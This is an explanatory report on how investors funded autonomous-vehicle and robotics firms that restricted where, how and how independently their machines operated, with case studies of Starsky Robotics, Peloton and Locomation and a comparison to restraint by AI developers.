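# How investors treated self-driving and robotics firms that limited what their machines do, and what this suggests about restraint by AI developers

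## Kinds of limit on autonomous systems, and how their developers are funded

An autonomous vehicle or robot uses sensors and software to do work that a person would otherwise do, such as hauling a trailer, carrying passengers or sorting parcels. Venture funds, carmakers and stock market investors have put many billions of dollars into the companies that build these machines. Some of these companies set out to remove the human entirely. Others accepted a scope limit, which is a deliberate restriction on where a system works, what it does, or how much it does without a human. Some companies in each group have failed and others have survived.

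Capability restraint is an AI developer's decision not to train, use or release a system, or to delay or restrict it, because of the harm it might do. A developer that holds back may lose customers and investors to one that does not, and the size of that loss is hard to predict. Autonomy firms offer some evidence, because several publicly restricted their products while competing for funding with rivals that did not. But the limits were quite different from firm to firm, and a firm may have reasons other than safety for limiting its product.

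### Place, people and tasks

Every self-driving system, except one that can drive anywhere, has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its engineers designed it for. A firm limits place when it keeps that domain small, say to one city or to highways in dry weather. It limits autonomy when it keeps a person involved, either in the driver's seat or at a screen elsewhere. It limits tasks when it builds a machine to do only part of a job, such as a warehouse robot arm that only lifts boxes off pallets.

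A firm can strictly limit where its vehicles drive and still aim to run them without people. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that lawmakers and companies both use, includes the example of a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution center 30 miles away, along one prescribed route and only in daylight. Nobody needs to sit in the cab. Gatik, whose trucks run short fixed routes between warehouses and shops, has a similar business.

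A rival on the same road might also run its trucks on every other highway in the country, at night and in the rain, but with a licensed driver at the wheel watching the whole time. The rival barely limits where its trucks drive but severely limits their autonomy. Either company could also limit the task by having its software only haul the trailer from gate to gate, while yard workers couple it, inspect it and back it up to the loading door.

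The two firms differ in their economics as well as their engineering. The port firm saves a driver's wages on every trip but can sell its service on only one route. The highway firm can sell everywhere but saves no wages, so it has to persuade customers to pay for other benefits, such as fewer crashes or lower fuel bills.

### The SAE levels

The most common scale for self-driving describes only how person and machine divide the work, based on two ideas. The "dynamic driving task" is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and reacting to it, but not choosing the destination. The "fallback" is the response when the system fails or is about to leave its operational design domain.

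| Level | Name | Who does the driving | Who handles the fallback | Restricted domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Person, with help on either steering or speed | Person | Yes |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System steers and controls speed; person watches the road and supervises | Person | Yes |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | Person, when the system asks | Yes |
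| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | Yes |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | No |

A level 3 system requires a human fallback who takes over when it cannot proceed, and it gives that person at least several seconds' notice. A level 4 system must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, meaning a stable stop, perhaps on the shoulder, even if no one responds.

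SAE International explicitly says that level 4 is not "better" than level 3 and that neither level indicates how safe a system is. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4 for decades, because physical barriers keep everything else out of their way. A level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. An investor therefore learns little from the label "level 4" without also knowing the domain in which the system operates.

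The label has another weakness for anyone studying how these firms are funded. Manufacturers assign levels to their own systems according to what they intend the finished product to do, and no test can determine the level. A prototype with an employee ready to take the wheel still counts as level 4 if the production version is meant to drive without one. A start-up can therefore truthfully call itself a level 4 company for years while all its trucks carry paid drivers. A better word for what a firm has achieved is "driverless", which means operating with nobody on board who is able or expected to drive.

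### People at a distance

Driverless vehicles still rely on people working remotely. In remote driving, a person steers the vehicle over a data link. In remote assistance, a person responds to the system's queries or suggests a path, but does not steer. SAE International does not count remote driving as automation, because a human is driving. It classes a system that sometimes needs a remote person to perform the fallback as level 3, but warns against calling the system unsafe for that reason. This classification matters for companies like Starsky Robotics, a trucking start-up that relied on remote drivers.

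Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, limits its remote staff to assistance. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a letter to a US senator, describes staff in Texas and Pennsylvania who can advise a truck about, for example, an unusual road closure. The truck's software acts on the advice only if it finds a safe way to do so, and the staff cannot operate the steering, brakes or accelerator. A truck that gets no answer makes a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla's remote staff, by contrast, can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 survey of seven autonomous-vehicle companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

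The choice between the two arrangements largely determines how many people a fleet needs. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) defines remote driving as requiring sustained monitoring, so in practice each moving vehicle takes up one person's attention. A remote assistant can cover many more vehicles. Waymo, the leading robotaxi operator, has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026), or roughly one for every 43 cars. All seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often their vehicles request help.

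Delay on the data link matters more for a remote driver than for a remote assistant. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous; at 65 miles per hour, a truck covers almost nine meters in that time. Nobody has established an equivalent threshold for assistance, where the vehicle continues to monitor the road itself. Still, federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo had told the senator that its software can reject such suggestions.

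### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lawmakers have started to base rules for automated driving on safety cases. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require manufacturers to make a safety case that a system poses no unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. The safety case would have to describe the full operational design domain, the hardware and its backups, the hazard analyses, and the criteria the manufacturer used to judge the results.

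The required level of safety varies from one text to another. The BUILD America 250 Act, a transport bill with a chapter on automated trucks, would require them to be at least as safe as human-driven trucks, according to the law firm Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*. The bill was still not law in mid-November 2026, when Wilson's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026) covered a campaign to abandon it. The first global rules, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, require both the absence of unreasonable risk and driving at least as good as a competent human's, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

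A safety case argues that a system is safe for a stated use, so a narrow domain makes it shorter. The port firm does not have to prove anything about snow, darkness or city cyclists. An investor could learn a good deal from a safety case about how close a company was to a driverless launch, and a member of the public could check whether a limit had any safety reasoning behind it. But outsiders may seldom see one, because the House bill requires manufacturers to hand over a safety case only on request. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety criticized the draft for this at a hearing, Smart Cities Dive reported.

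### Reasons for a limit

A firm may restrict a system because a wider version might hurt people, because a narrower version is easier to build, or because customers will pay for it sooner. The port truck fits all three motives. Running only in daylight on a fixed road avoids many hazards, spares the engineers years of work on rare situations, and gives the firm a product it can sell. SAE International observes that limits on the operational design domain generally reflect what the technology can do, and adds in a footnote that they may instead reflect "revenue potential and risk management strategies".

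A narrow product is therefore not by itself a safety measure. The firm's words or actions have to show that safety was the motive. Statements from the time help somewhat, particularly if the firm made them before money ran short and it needed a flattering account of itself. Conduct is stronger evidence. Safety is a plausible motive if a firm turned away paying work that its software could handle, or kept drivers aboard while investors pressed it to remove them. If it widened the domain as soon as the software could cope, the limit was probably an engineering one. A published condition for lifting the limit, such as a finished safety case, is also some evidence of a safety motive, provided the firm then keeps to it.

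Some limits are set by law, and a company that complies with them is not showing restraint of its own. For example, the trucking provisions that Sidley describes would require a human on board any commercial vehicle that mainly carries children or carries hazardous materials. Limiting human control can also be a precaution. Interiano presents the lack of remote steering in Aurora's trucks as a security feature, since it leaves no remote controls for an intruder to take over. SAE International likewise accepts that designers of level 4 systems may lock users out of the fallback to reduce the risk of a crash.

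### How the money works

Autonomy firms usually spend for years before they earn much, so they depend on repeated sales of shares. A seed round pays for a small team and a prototype. Series A, B, C and D rounds follow, typically in rising amounts, though the letters mark only the order. In each round the firm issues new shares at a negotiated price, which implies a valuation for the whole company. For example, if a truck developer sells a fifth of its shares for $60 million, it is valued at $300 million but has only the $60 million to spend.

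Venture capital funds, which lead most of these rounds, expect many of their investments to fail and count on a few enormous successes to make up for them. They therefore have reason to care about how large a company could become, and a firm that promises to stay on one kind of road limits its potential size. Strategic investors are companies in a related business, such as truck makers, retailers or chip suppliers, that invest partly to get the technology or to secure a supplier. A retailer may value a truck that serves its own warehouses even if the truck can do nothing else. However, the retailer's money is less dependable in one way, because a change in its plans can end the support.

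Some firms raise money by listing on a stock exchange. One route is the SPAC (special purpose acquisition company), a listed shell company that takes a private firm public by merging with it. Investors buy shares in the shell before they know which firm it will merge with, and their cash goes into a trust. Once the shell's managers propose a merger, shareholders can ask for their money back. If most of them do, the firm goes public with far less cash than was announced, unless other investors have agreed to put in more.

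What finally kills a firm is an empty bank account, and runway measures how long it can operate before that happens:

runway = cash / (spending per month − revenue per month)

Suppose the imaginary truck developer spends $5 million a month and earns $1 million. Its $60 million lasts 60 / (5 − 1) = 15 months. If raising the next round takes six months, it has about nine in which to produce something that will impress new investors. Now let it give up night driving and long routes. Spending falls to $4 million, a customer on the remaining route raises revenue to $1.5 million, and the runway stretches to 60 / 2.5 = 24 months. But the same decision might have driven away its only customer. Then the sum is 60 / 4, which is 15 months again, and the firm has a smaller market to describe to the next investor. A limit can lengthen or shorten a company's life depending on what it does to costs and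 sales, quite apart from what it does for safety. (Once revenue covers spending, the formula no longer applies and the firm can carry on without new investors.)

Five measures make it possible to compare firms as different as a robotaxi operator and a maker of warehouse robots. Money raised is the total that investors actually paid in. Valuation is what the whole company was worth at its latest funding round, sale or stock market price, and it can fall sharply while the company still has the cash it raised. Survival means that the firm was still operating in December 2026. Exit terms cover whether investors got out through a listing, a sale or a closure, and how much they recovered. A sale for less than the money raised is a rescue at best. The fifth measure is whether the firm kept its limit. A company that wins its next round by promising to drop its limit does well on the other four measures,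 but it is poor evidence that investors will pay for restraint.

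## Starsky Robotics: remote drivers and a failed funding round

Starsky Robotics was a San Francisco start-up that developed trucks with nobody in the cab. Its software drove on the highway, and a truck driver in an office steered by remote control on local streets. Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, its co-founder and chief executive, started work on the idea in September 2015, according to his launch post, *Starsky Robotics* (2017). The company closed in March 2020 after a funding round collapsed, and he then wrote that its heavy investment in safety had mattered little to investors. If he was right, the case is fairly direct evidence that caution puts firms at a disadvantage. But founders have a reason to explain a failure in flattering terms, and Starsky also had an unfinished product and a loss-making trucking fleet.

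### Highway software and remote drivers

Seltz-Axmacher started from the fact that trucking companies struggle to find people who will spend a month at a time on the road. He thought they would find more if drivers could work in an office and go home at night. A Starsky driver would use a data link to steer the truck from the distribution center to the highway, hand over to the software, and take control again at the exit. In February 2017 one of the company's trucks hauled 5,000 pounds of freight through Florida this way. *Starsky Robotics Raises $16.5M for Self-Driving Trucks* (Crowe, 2018) reports that the truck covered 120 miles on its own and another 20 with remote guidance.

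This was a modest aim for the time. In 2017, SupplyChainBrain contrasted it with the work at Ford and Waymo, which wanted vehicles that needed no human oversight. The trade press called Starsky's system both level 4 and level 5. It was certainly not level 5. Level 4 fits the highway part of the trip, where the truck was supposed to come to a safe stop by itself if something broke, but not the remote driving on local streets.

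The savings depended on how many trucks one person could look after. Seltz-Axmacher told Fortune (2017) that it would be between 10 and 30. That is plausible for long trips. If each truck needs 20 minutes of steering a day, one person on an eight-hour shift could serve 24 trucks, as long as no two needed steering at once. But on the Florida trip, remote guidance covered a seventh of the distance, presumably on the slower roads. It would then have taken more than a seventh of the time, so one driver could serve fewer than seven such trucks. The company later concentrated on short, repeatable routes, according to Overdrive's *'Venture capital is a little fickle'*. On short routes, the remote driver steers for a larger part of each trip.

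In early 2017, Starsky planned to sign contracts with trucking companies. It set up its own trucking company the same year to bring in revenue and test the system, and Seltz-Axmacher came to believe that Starsky should haul the freight itself. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Starsky Robotics Takes its Final Bow* (2020), he thought trucking companies were poor customers for new technology and would take years to adopt it.

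He also had an engineering reason. A typical truck covers about 450 miles a day, which takes eight hours or less, he told Heavy Duty Trucking in a later interview. An early robot truck could therefore spend 10 to 15 hours a day parked at a rest stop, waiting out rain, hail or heavy traffic. A customer who had bought the truck might want it on the road anyway. Because Starsky ran its own trucks, it could decide when they drove and so keep their operational design domain narrow.

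Investors accepted the plan at first. Dynamo Ventures, an early backer, wrote in *Announcing our Investment in Starsky Robotics* that it invested because it admired the founders' energy, their ability to attract talented people, and their willingness to work with truck drivers instead of against them. In February 2018 a Starsky truck drove seven miles at 35 miles per hour with nobody aboard, on a Florida road closed to other traffic. The next month the company, which had 21 employees, raised a $16.5 million Series A led by Shasta Ventures. Axios (2018) listed Y Combinator and Trucks.vc among the other investors.

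### What the safety work consisted of

Seltz-Axmacher wrote that safety engineering was "more or less the only thing we did" from September 2017 until June 2019 (quoted in Posky, 2020, *Starsky Robotics Shuts Down, CEO Says Self-driving Industry Is Losing Steam*). The engineers first had to document the system thoroughly enough to know which conditions would make it fail and how bad each failure would be. They then had to measure how often those conditions occurred to estimate how likely a truck was to hurt someone. They also built a backup system, tested the truck until something failed, fixed the fault and started again.

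To rank the dangers, Seltz-Axmacher used a simplified version of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems. He set it out on HackerNoon, a technology publishing site, in 2018:

risk score = severity × exposure × controllability

Severity is the harm a failure would cause, and exposure is how likely the truck is to encounter that failure. The controllability score rises as a failure becomes harder to handle. A flat tire scores low because almost any driver can cope with one, while a total failure of the truck's perception system scores very high if the cab is empty. Seltz-Axmacher said the easiest way to "cheat" on controllability is to keep a trained driver behind the wheel, as most of the industry was doing. Once Starsky removed the driver, its engineers needed another way to handle every failure on the list.

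Starsky limited what its software had to do. Walter Stockwell, the company's director of safety policy, described the approach on HackerNoon when Starsky published a safety self-assessment in December 2018. Starsky would approve exact stretches of highway for particular light, weather and traffic. Within those limits, the software had narrow jobs, such as keeping the truck in its lane or matching its speed to the traffic ahead, and the engineers could set a performance standard for each job and test against it. If the cameras could not reliably find a road's lane lines in bad weather, the truck would not drive there in those conditions. A truck that detected a fault would pull over, with the remote driver helping if the connection still worked.

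In May 2019 the company tested this last part on an expressway near Tampa, with a driver in the cab. FreightWaves' *Starsky Robotics tests self-driving truck on Florida highway* reported that engineers simulated the failure of a component, such as a camera, and checked that the truck detected it and stopped safely. They also counted consecutive trips in which the safety driver never had to do anything. Seltz-Axmacher told Heavy Duty Trucking that after a long enough run of these trips, it was a good statistical bet that the next one would not need a safety driver either.

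He put the chance of a fatal accident on the eventual unmanned run at one in a million. No small company could show that by counting trips. After n trips without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, so the claim would take some three million clean trips. The only practical route is to multiply smaller estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the truck meets a failure it cannot handle on one trip in 1,000, that the backup then fails one time in 100, and that one in ten of those double failures kills someone:

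1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000

Confirming the first figure would take about 3,000 clean trips, which is far more manageable. But the calculation is only as reliable as its weakest estimate, and it is wrong if the same fault can disable both the main system and the backup. An outsider would have to examine all the evidence behind it to know whether to believe it.

In June 2019, a Starsky truck with nobody aboard drove 9.4 miles on the Florida Turnpike and reached 55 miles per hour. A remote operator about 200 miles away drove it for roughly two-tenths of a mile at the start and end. Starsky was the first company to run a truck on an open highway with nobody aboard.

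Seltz-Axmacher's description of the period is somewhat exaggerated. Stockwell joined after the Series A, around April 2018, and by then the company had also hauled hurricane relief supplies and made its closed-road run. In 2019 it was also expanding its fleet. But the self-assessment and the fault tests date from before the money ran short, so he did not invent the safety effort afterwards to excuse a failure. The narrow domain is weaker evidence of caution. He defended it mainly by arguing that robots drive badly in difficult conditions, which is an engineering motive, though the restriction also made the trucks safer.

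### The collapse of the Series B

Starsky expected to raise another $20 million in November 2019. An investor backed out at the last minute and the whole round failed, according to Paul Schlegel, the senior vice president who ran the trucking fleet. He gave his account in FreightWaves' *Mass layoffs reported after Starsky Robotics fails to find buyer, investors*.

The fleet was in trouble at the same time. Schlegel had expanded it from a few trucks to as many as 50 in about nine months, but freight rates then dropped. On December 4 the company told its drivers in an email, quoted in FreightWaves' *Starsky Robotics downsizes over-the-road trucking fleet*, that the fleet was running at a loss. The company also blamed the cost of insurance, repairs and leases. Schlegel closed the fleet and laid off its drivers.

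An internal document of December 16 listed Embark, Cruise, Tesla, Nikola and Amazon as interested in parts of the team. FreightWaves' *Starsky Robotics seeks potential buyers as autonomous startup struggles to raise funds* reported that the company had enough cash to last until the end of January. Six months earlier, Starsky had announced plans for 25 driverless trucks by 2020, but these never materialized. It found no buyer. About 85% of the engineers found jobs at competitors, including Waymo, Cruise and TuSimple, and Seltz-Axmacher announced the closure on March 19, 2020, in a post called *The End of Starsky Robotics*. The pandemic was beginning to hurt the whole industry, and Cruise reportedly cut nearly 8% of its staff that May (Fortune, 2020), but the pandemic cannot explain Starsky's closure because the company had run out of money in January.

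Starsky closed its Series A in March 2018 and ran out of cash just under 23 months later. Leaving aside any borrowing, this means it spent roughly $0.7 million a month more than it earned, or up to $0.9 million if most of its earlier money was still in the bank when the round closed. At that rate, another $20 million would have lasted about two years.

### Seltz-Axmacher's explanation

By March 2020 Starsky had raised much less than other self-driving truck companies. The figures below are from Crunchbase, a database of start-up funding, as cited in FreightWaves' *What autonomous truck startups can learn from Starsky's failure*, except for Embark's, which is from December 2019.

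| Company | Money raised | Multiple of Starsky's total |
|---|---|---|
| Starsky | $20.3 million | 1 |
| Ike | $52 million | 2.6 |
| Embark | More than $117 million | 5.8 |
| Plus | About $200 million | 10 |
| TuSimple | About $298 million | 15 |

Seltz-Axmacher gave several reasons why investors were not interested, the first being that they could not see the safety work. Investors expect founders to lie to them, he wrote, so they had no reason to believe his one-in-a-million figure. If they did not know how hard an unmanned run was, they could not tell whether a rival would manage one the following week. He also struggled to interest journalists in safety. In January 2019 he met his heads of safety and public relations to work out how to make it exciting enough to cover. They had just pitched the self-assessment to a reporter he considered particularly smart, who wrote mostly about the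 remote driving instead.

Investors were impressed by rivals whose trucks could sometimes decide to change lanes, or drive on surface streets with the help of a map. Seltz-Axmacher estimated that it takes 10 to 1,000 times more work to get from "sometimes working" to statistically reliable. In an interview reported by Gizmodo Australia, he said investors "measured progress on interesting features" because few Silicon Valley companies had ever shipped a product that could kill people if it failed.

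His third reason concerned profit margins, not safety. He had realized too late that venture capitalists would rather back a $1 billion business with a 90% margin than a $5 billion business with a 50% margin, even if the two grew equally fast and needed the same capital. That preference would look irrational if capital needs really were equal, because, if those figures are yearly sales, the first business earns $0.9 billion before overheads and the second $2.5 billion. But a trucking operator needs more capital than a software company, since each new truck costs money to buy or lease, insure and repair, whereas another copy of a program costs almost nothing. Starsky's fleet was also nowhere near a 50% margin in late 2019.

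### Other explanations

Seltz-Axmacher himself blamed the shutdown on timing "more than anything else", rather than mainly on safety, in a passage that Crowe (2020) quotes in *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown*. Trucking had been in recession for about 18 months, and disappointing stock market listings in 2019 had put investors off technology companies generally.

Much of this is accurate. Companies in what the research firm PitchBook calls the mobility sector, which also includes electric vehicles and scooters, raised $33.5 billion in 2019, according to Posky. That was $25.2 billion less than in 2018, a fall of 43%. Cruise and Tesla both delayed their robotaxi launches that year, according to the review *Driverless Cars Stall*. But a falling market does not explain why particular firms failed, and the sector still raised far more than the $20 million Starsky needed.

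Other sources best support the objection to the business model. Layoffs.fyi's *Starsky Robotics* (2020), an entry on a job-cuts tracker, attributes the failed round to concerns about an "asset-heavy, low-margin business model" and does not mention safety. Schlegel agreed, telling CCJ in *Funding dries up for autonomous developer Starksy Robotics* (2020) that investors wanted to pay for engineers and then sell the idea to someone else. But he was defending his own part of the company, which he called "very close to making money" only weeks after it had told its drivers of a loss. A former driver told FreightWaves that the fleet depended on brokers for its loads and often delivered late, and that potential buyers wanted only the technology.

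The product was also unfinished. Seltz-Axmacher told Heavy Duty Trucking that driving the Turnpike stretch all day, every day would probably have taken another couple of years of work. By the estimate above, that is about how long the Series B would have lasted. An investor who fully understood the safety work could still have concluded that $20 million would buy regular service on eight or nine miles of road, and that the company would then need more money. Seltz-Axmacher later complained that investors would not fund the last stage of making the system fully reliable, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. That may be true, but the complaint is more about cost and delay than about investors overlooking safety.

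The failed sale is another reason for doubt. Rival developers could judge safety engineering far better than a venture fund could, and Starsky had hosted at least one of them, Embark, but none bought the company. They may still have valued the work, because they could hire the engineers without buying the company once Starsky ran out of cash, and most of the engineers did go to competitors.

No investor who declined to fund Starsky seems to have publicly explained why. Dynamo Ventures, an early investor, later praised the company's attention to safety in the notes to a podcast, *Building Safe & Reliable Autonomous Trucks with Stefan Seltz-Axmacher*, but a fund has reason to praise a company it partly owns. Brad Templeton, who had advised Starsky before it got going, is the closest we have to an informed outsider. His blog post, *Starsky Robotics is very open about why their robotruck company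 died* (2020), lists the founder's reasons, including what venture capitalists want and a "lack of love for safety", without endorsing any of them.

On this evidence, the trucking fleet and the bad market were probably the main reasons the funding round failed. The safety work may have contributed indirectly, by taking up much of 21 months that the engineers could have spent building things investors liked to see. The table fits that reading, since the company that had run a truck with nobody in it on an open highway had raised the least. But those totals built up over several years, and the companies differed in other ways that matter to investors. TuSimple, for example, had the parcel company UPS as a shareholder.

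### The forecasts and Polymath Robotics

Seltz-Axmacher ended his post by predicting that companies relying on software to make all the driving decisions would lose momentum for two years. He expected a few years with almost no investment to follow and thought that, with luck, someone would run another unmanned highway test within about five years. He also guessed that software would match human drivers only at level 3, with a person ready to take over, and said nobody should build a business that depended on more than that.

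The forecast about money was wrong at first and then partly right. TuSimple raised more than $1 billion when it listed on the stock market in April 2021, although it later gave up trucking altogether. The slump came in 2022, when Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding the robotaxi developer Argo AI and it closed. In *Argo.ai Is a Canary in the Coal Mine for "Robotaxi or Bust"*, ABI Research named Starsky among the earlier casualties and expected more to follow. But investment never came close to stopping. Waymo alone raised $5.6 billion in 2024. Shasta Ventures, which had led Starsky's Series A, was still backing autonomous vehicles in early 2026, when The Robot Report listed it among the investors in Overland AI, which develops military ground vehicles.

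He was also too pessimistic about the technology. TuSimple ran a truck with nobody aboard on an Arizona highway in December 2021, less than two years after his post. Waymo's robotaxis now run without a human driver, so the technology was not limited to level 3. His five-year estimate was about right for regular driverless freight service, which Aurora began in Texas in spring 2025.

These mistakes strengthen his complaint about timing. At its old rate of spending, Starsky could have operated on a completed Series B until the winter of 2021–22. It would have sought its next round during the 2021 boom, when investors were paying high prices for companies that had achieved much less than an unmanned highway run.

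In 2021 Seltz-Axmacher founded Polymath Robotics with Ilia Baranov, an engineer who had worked on Amazon's Astro home robot. Polymath sells software that makes industrial vehicles autonomous, mostly in closed environments such as farms and mines, according to Edge Infrastructure Review. It has kept two of Starsky's ideas, restricted driving areas and remote operators. In ForConstructionPros' *Autonomy Comes for Bulldozers, More Equipment Classes*, Seltz-Axmacher described one of its products, a bulldozer that an operator drives remotely whenever it is not driving itself. But Polymath leaves owning and running the machines, the part of Starsky's business that investors disliked most, to other companies.

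Polymath Robotics has also found a way to charge for reliability. Its job advertisement, *Senior Verification & Validation (V&V) Engineer*, seeks someone to write acceptance tests and pass criteria for each stage of a contract, so that engineering work turns into "accepted, paid milestones". A customer who pays for a bulldozer only after it passes a test has reason to examine the results closely. Polymath was still operating in November 2026, with a team of 25.

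## Firms that kept human drivers in the system: Peloton, Locomation, Phantom Auto and Fernride

Starsky's remote drivers were supposed to steer only at the start and end of each trip. Four other companies gave human drivers a larger role. Peloton Technology and Locomation kept a driver in the front truck of a convoy. Phantom Auto and Fernride moved drivers to desks, where they operated forklifts and yard trucks over a data link. Investors put more than $300 million into the four, and by the end of 2025 none was still independent.

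### Platooning and Peloton Technology

Platooning links trucks electronically so that one can follow another more closely than would otherwise be safe. The truck behind meets less air resistance, so it burns less fuel. Martin Daum, who then ran Daimler's truck business, described a gap of 15 meters (Shiers, 2019, *Daimler to pull plug on truck platooning*). A truck at 65 miles per hour covers that distance in about half a second, too little time for a driver to react if the truck ahead brakes hard. When the lead truck in a platoon brakes, it signals the truck behind by radio, and a computer there applies the brakes almost at once.

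Peloton Technology, a Silicon Valley start-up, developed truck platooning as a driver assistance product. Its PlatoonPro system was only level 1 and needed a driver in both trucks, according to SAE International's *Q&A* with chief executive Josh Switkes. In April 2017 Peloton was about to close a $60 million Series B, which would bring its total funding to $78 million. *Automated Trucking Startup Peloton Drafts $60 Million in Funding* (Korosec, 2017) listed many strategic investors, including UPS, Intel, Lockheed Martin and the venture arm of the truck maker Volvo. Peloton said independent tests had shown a 10% fuel saving for the following truck, and it planned to start selling the system that year.

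Daimler had tested platoons for several years, especially in the United States, where it expected the largest benefits. In January 2019 Daimler Trucks (2019) announced that it had found no business case for platoons in American long-distance trucking. The fuel savings were smaller than expected even in perfect conditions, and they shrank further whenever the trucks became separated, because the rear truck had to accelerate to catch up. Daum said the savings did not justify the cost of the equipment, according to *Daimler Nixes Platooning, Focuses on Automation* (Park, 2019).

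Some invented numbers show how little money was at stake. Suppose each truck burns $60,000 of diesel a year, each driver costs $80,000, and two trucks manage to stay linked for half their miles. If the follower saves 10% of its fuel while linked, the pair saves:

$60,000 × 10% × 1/2 = $3,000 a year

That sum has to pay for equipment in both trucks and leave some money for the customer and Peloton. If different carriers own the trucks, they also have to agree on who gets it. CCJ's *Don't count truck platooning out just yet* pointed out that the driver in front has little reason to take part unless both trucks belong to the same company, and that other motorists will not reliably leave a platoon alone.

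Switkes disputed Daimler's conclusion, citing Peloton's own early operations. Daimler's finding applied to new, highly aerodynamic trucks, so a fleet of older trucks might have saved more. Daimler also had a competing product to promote, because it was about to put €500 million into level 4 trucks. But it had spent years testing the idea and would have profited from selling the equipment, which were reasons not to understate the results.

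Daimler decided at the same time to skip level 3, which still needs a driver ready to take over. It said level 3 would not benefit truck customers enough to cover the cost of the technology. The same reasoning applies to any product that keeps a driver in each cab, since the carrier still pays a full wage.

In July 2019 Peloton announced a different system, in which a human would drive the lead truck and the follower would drive itself at level 4 with nobody at the wheel. In the invented example, removing the second driver saves $80,000, more than 25 times the value of the fuel saved. Switkes argued that following a human-driven truck would avoid many of the problems of a self-driving truck travelling alone. Peloton ceased operations in 2021, before it could prove this. Gehm (2022), in *Platooning still promising for trucking*, gives no cause for the closure but treats it as another sign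 that platooning's promise may have faded.

Safety was part of Peloton's pitch, since it offered to make a dangerous way of driving safe, but there is no sign that it kept both drivers as a precaution. Switkes had told Korosec in 2017 that platooning was only a first step toward more automation. Most likely, the product failed first because it saved customers too little, and then Peloton ran out of money before it could finish a better one.

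### Locomation's two-truck relay

Veterans of Carnegie Mellon University's robotics center founded Locomation in Pittsburgh in 2018. They started from the idea, which Peloton reached late, that most of the saving would come from the drivers' time. In Locomation's relay system, two drivers would leave a depot in separate trucks and form a convoy on the highway. The driver of the second truck would switch on the automated system, clock out and sleep. Drivers may spend up to 11 hours at the wheel in a shift, so the trucks would swap places when the leader's hours ran out.

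Two drivers working separately can keep two trucks moving for 11 hours each, or 22 truck-hours a day. In the relay, both trucks can move for up to 22 hours, giving up to 44 truck-hours from the same amount of human driving. This halves the driving labor per truck-hour, but how much the carrier saves depends on what it pays the second driver to rest. Wilson Logistics, Locomation's first customer, had not decided how to pay for those hours, although its chief executive expected the job to pay a premium.

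In August 2020 the two companies completed an eight-day trial between Portland, Oregon, and Nampa, Idaho. *Autonomous Convoy Developer Locomation Completes Initial Phase of Fleet Testing* (Park, 2020) reported that the convoy delivered 14 commercial loads and ran in automated mode about half the time. A safety driver and an engineer rode in the second truck. Hills and curves were still difficult, partly because a heavier truck climbs more slowly and descends faster than a lighter one.

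Locomation estimated that its finished system would cut operating costs per mile by 30%, partly by reducing fuel use by 8%. No carrier ever ran the finished system, so these figures remained projections. Fuel savings would account for only a small part of the total. If fuel made up 25% of operating costs and drivers 40% (shares invented for illustration), using 8% less fuel would cut total costs by 2%, and halving labor costs would cut them by 20%. The remaining 8 points would have to come from using each truck for more hours a day.

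The second driver was on board but could not serve as a fallback, because nobody can wake up and take control of a truck following another at about 20 feet. The second truck therefore had to work at level 4. Locomation had made this easier by leaving route choices and unusual traffic to the lead driver, so the software had fewer rare events to handle. Park asked what would happen if the lead driver fell asleep and drove off the road. Çetin Meriçli, the chief executive, replied that the second truck would normally follow the planned route instead of the lead truck, and that the company was still working on such cases.

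Meriçli's reasons for keeping a human in front were mostly practical. He thought removing drivers in one step was unrealistic because they do much more than steer, and he wanted to focus on "the parts of full autonomy that can be sold today". Locomation and its customers also called the system safe, but the company expected to remove the drivers eventually.

In August 2022 Locomation announced an eight-year agreement with Stevens Trucking, an Oklahoma carrier, covering up to 500 trucks (Locomation, 2022). Stevens had only a little over 300 tractors at the time, and it would start deploying the system only if the technology worked. The deal with Wilson was similar. It began with at least 124 trucks, with more than 2,000 planned later, about twice Wilson's fleet. PGT Trucking and Christenson Transportation had also signed. These agreements showed that carriers wanted what Locomation was promising,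 but they would bring in little or no money until the product was ready.

Meriçli had aimed for a small commercial launch in early 2022. By early 2023, Locomation's system was still not ready and the company could not raise more money. Finch Fulton, its vice president of policy, blamed macroeconomic conditions and said the company had needed the money to get the product ready for commercial use. Transport Topics' *Autonomous Truck Startup Locomation Laying Off Employees* reported in February 2023 that most of the estimated 80 staff would lose their jobs within days. Crunchbase estimated that Locomation had raised $57 million, while PitchBook estimated $105 million, including $15 million in October 2022.

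The day after the first reports that Locomation was closing, Meriçli told FreightWaves in an email, "We are not shutting down." He said the company had laid off most of its non-engineering staff and was still running 200-mile convoy tests, according to *Autonomous platooning startup Locomation denies reports of its demise*. By April, Locomation had sold substantially all of its assets, including its vehicles and software, according to *Locomation sells AI autonomous trucking solutions business* (2023), a notice from Jones Day, the law firm that advised on the sale. Pittsburgh Inno reported that Meriçli became chief executive of Atlas Robotics, which makes self-driving forklifts, and that his brother Tekin, Locomation's technology chief, joined him there.

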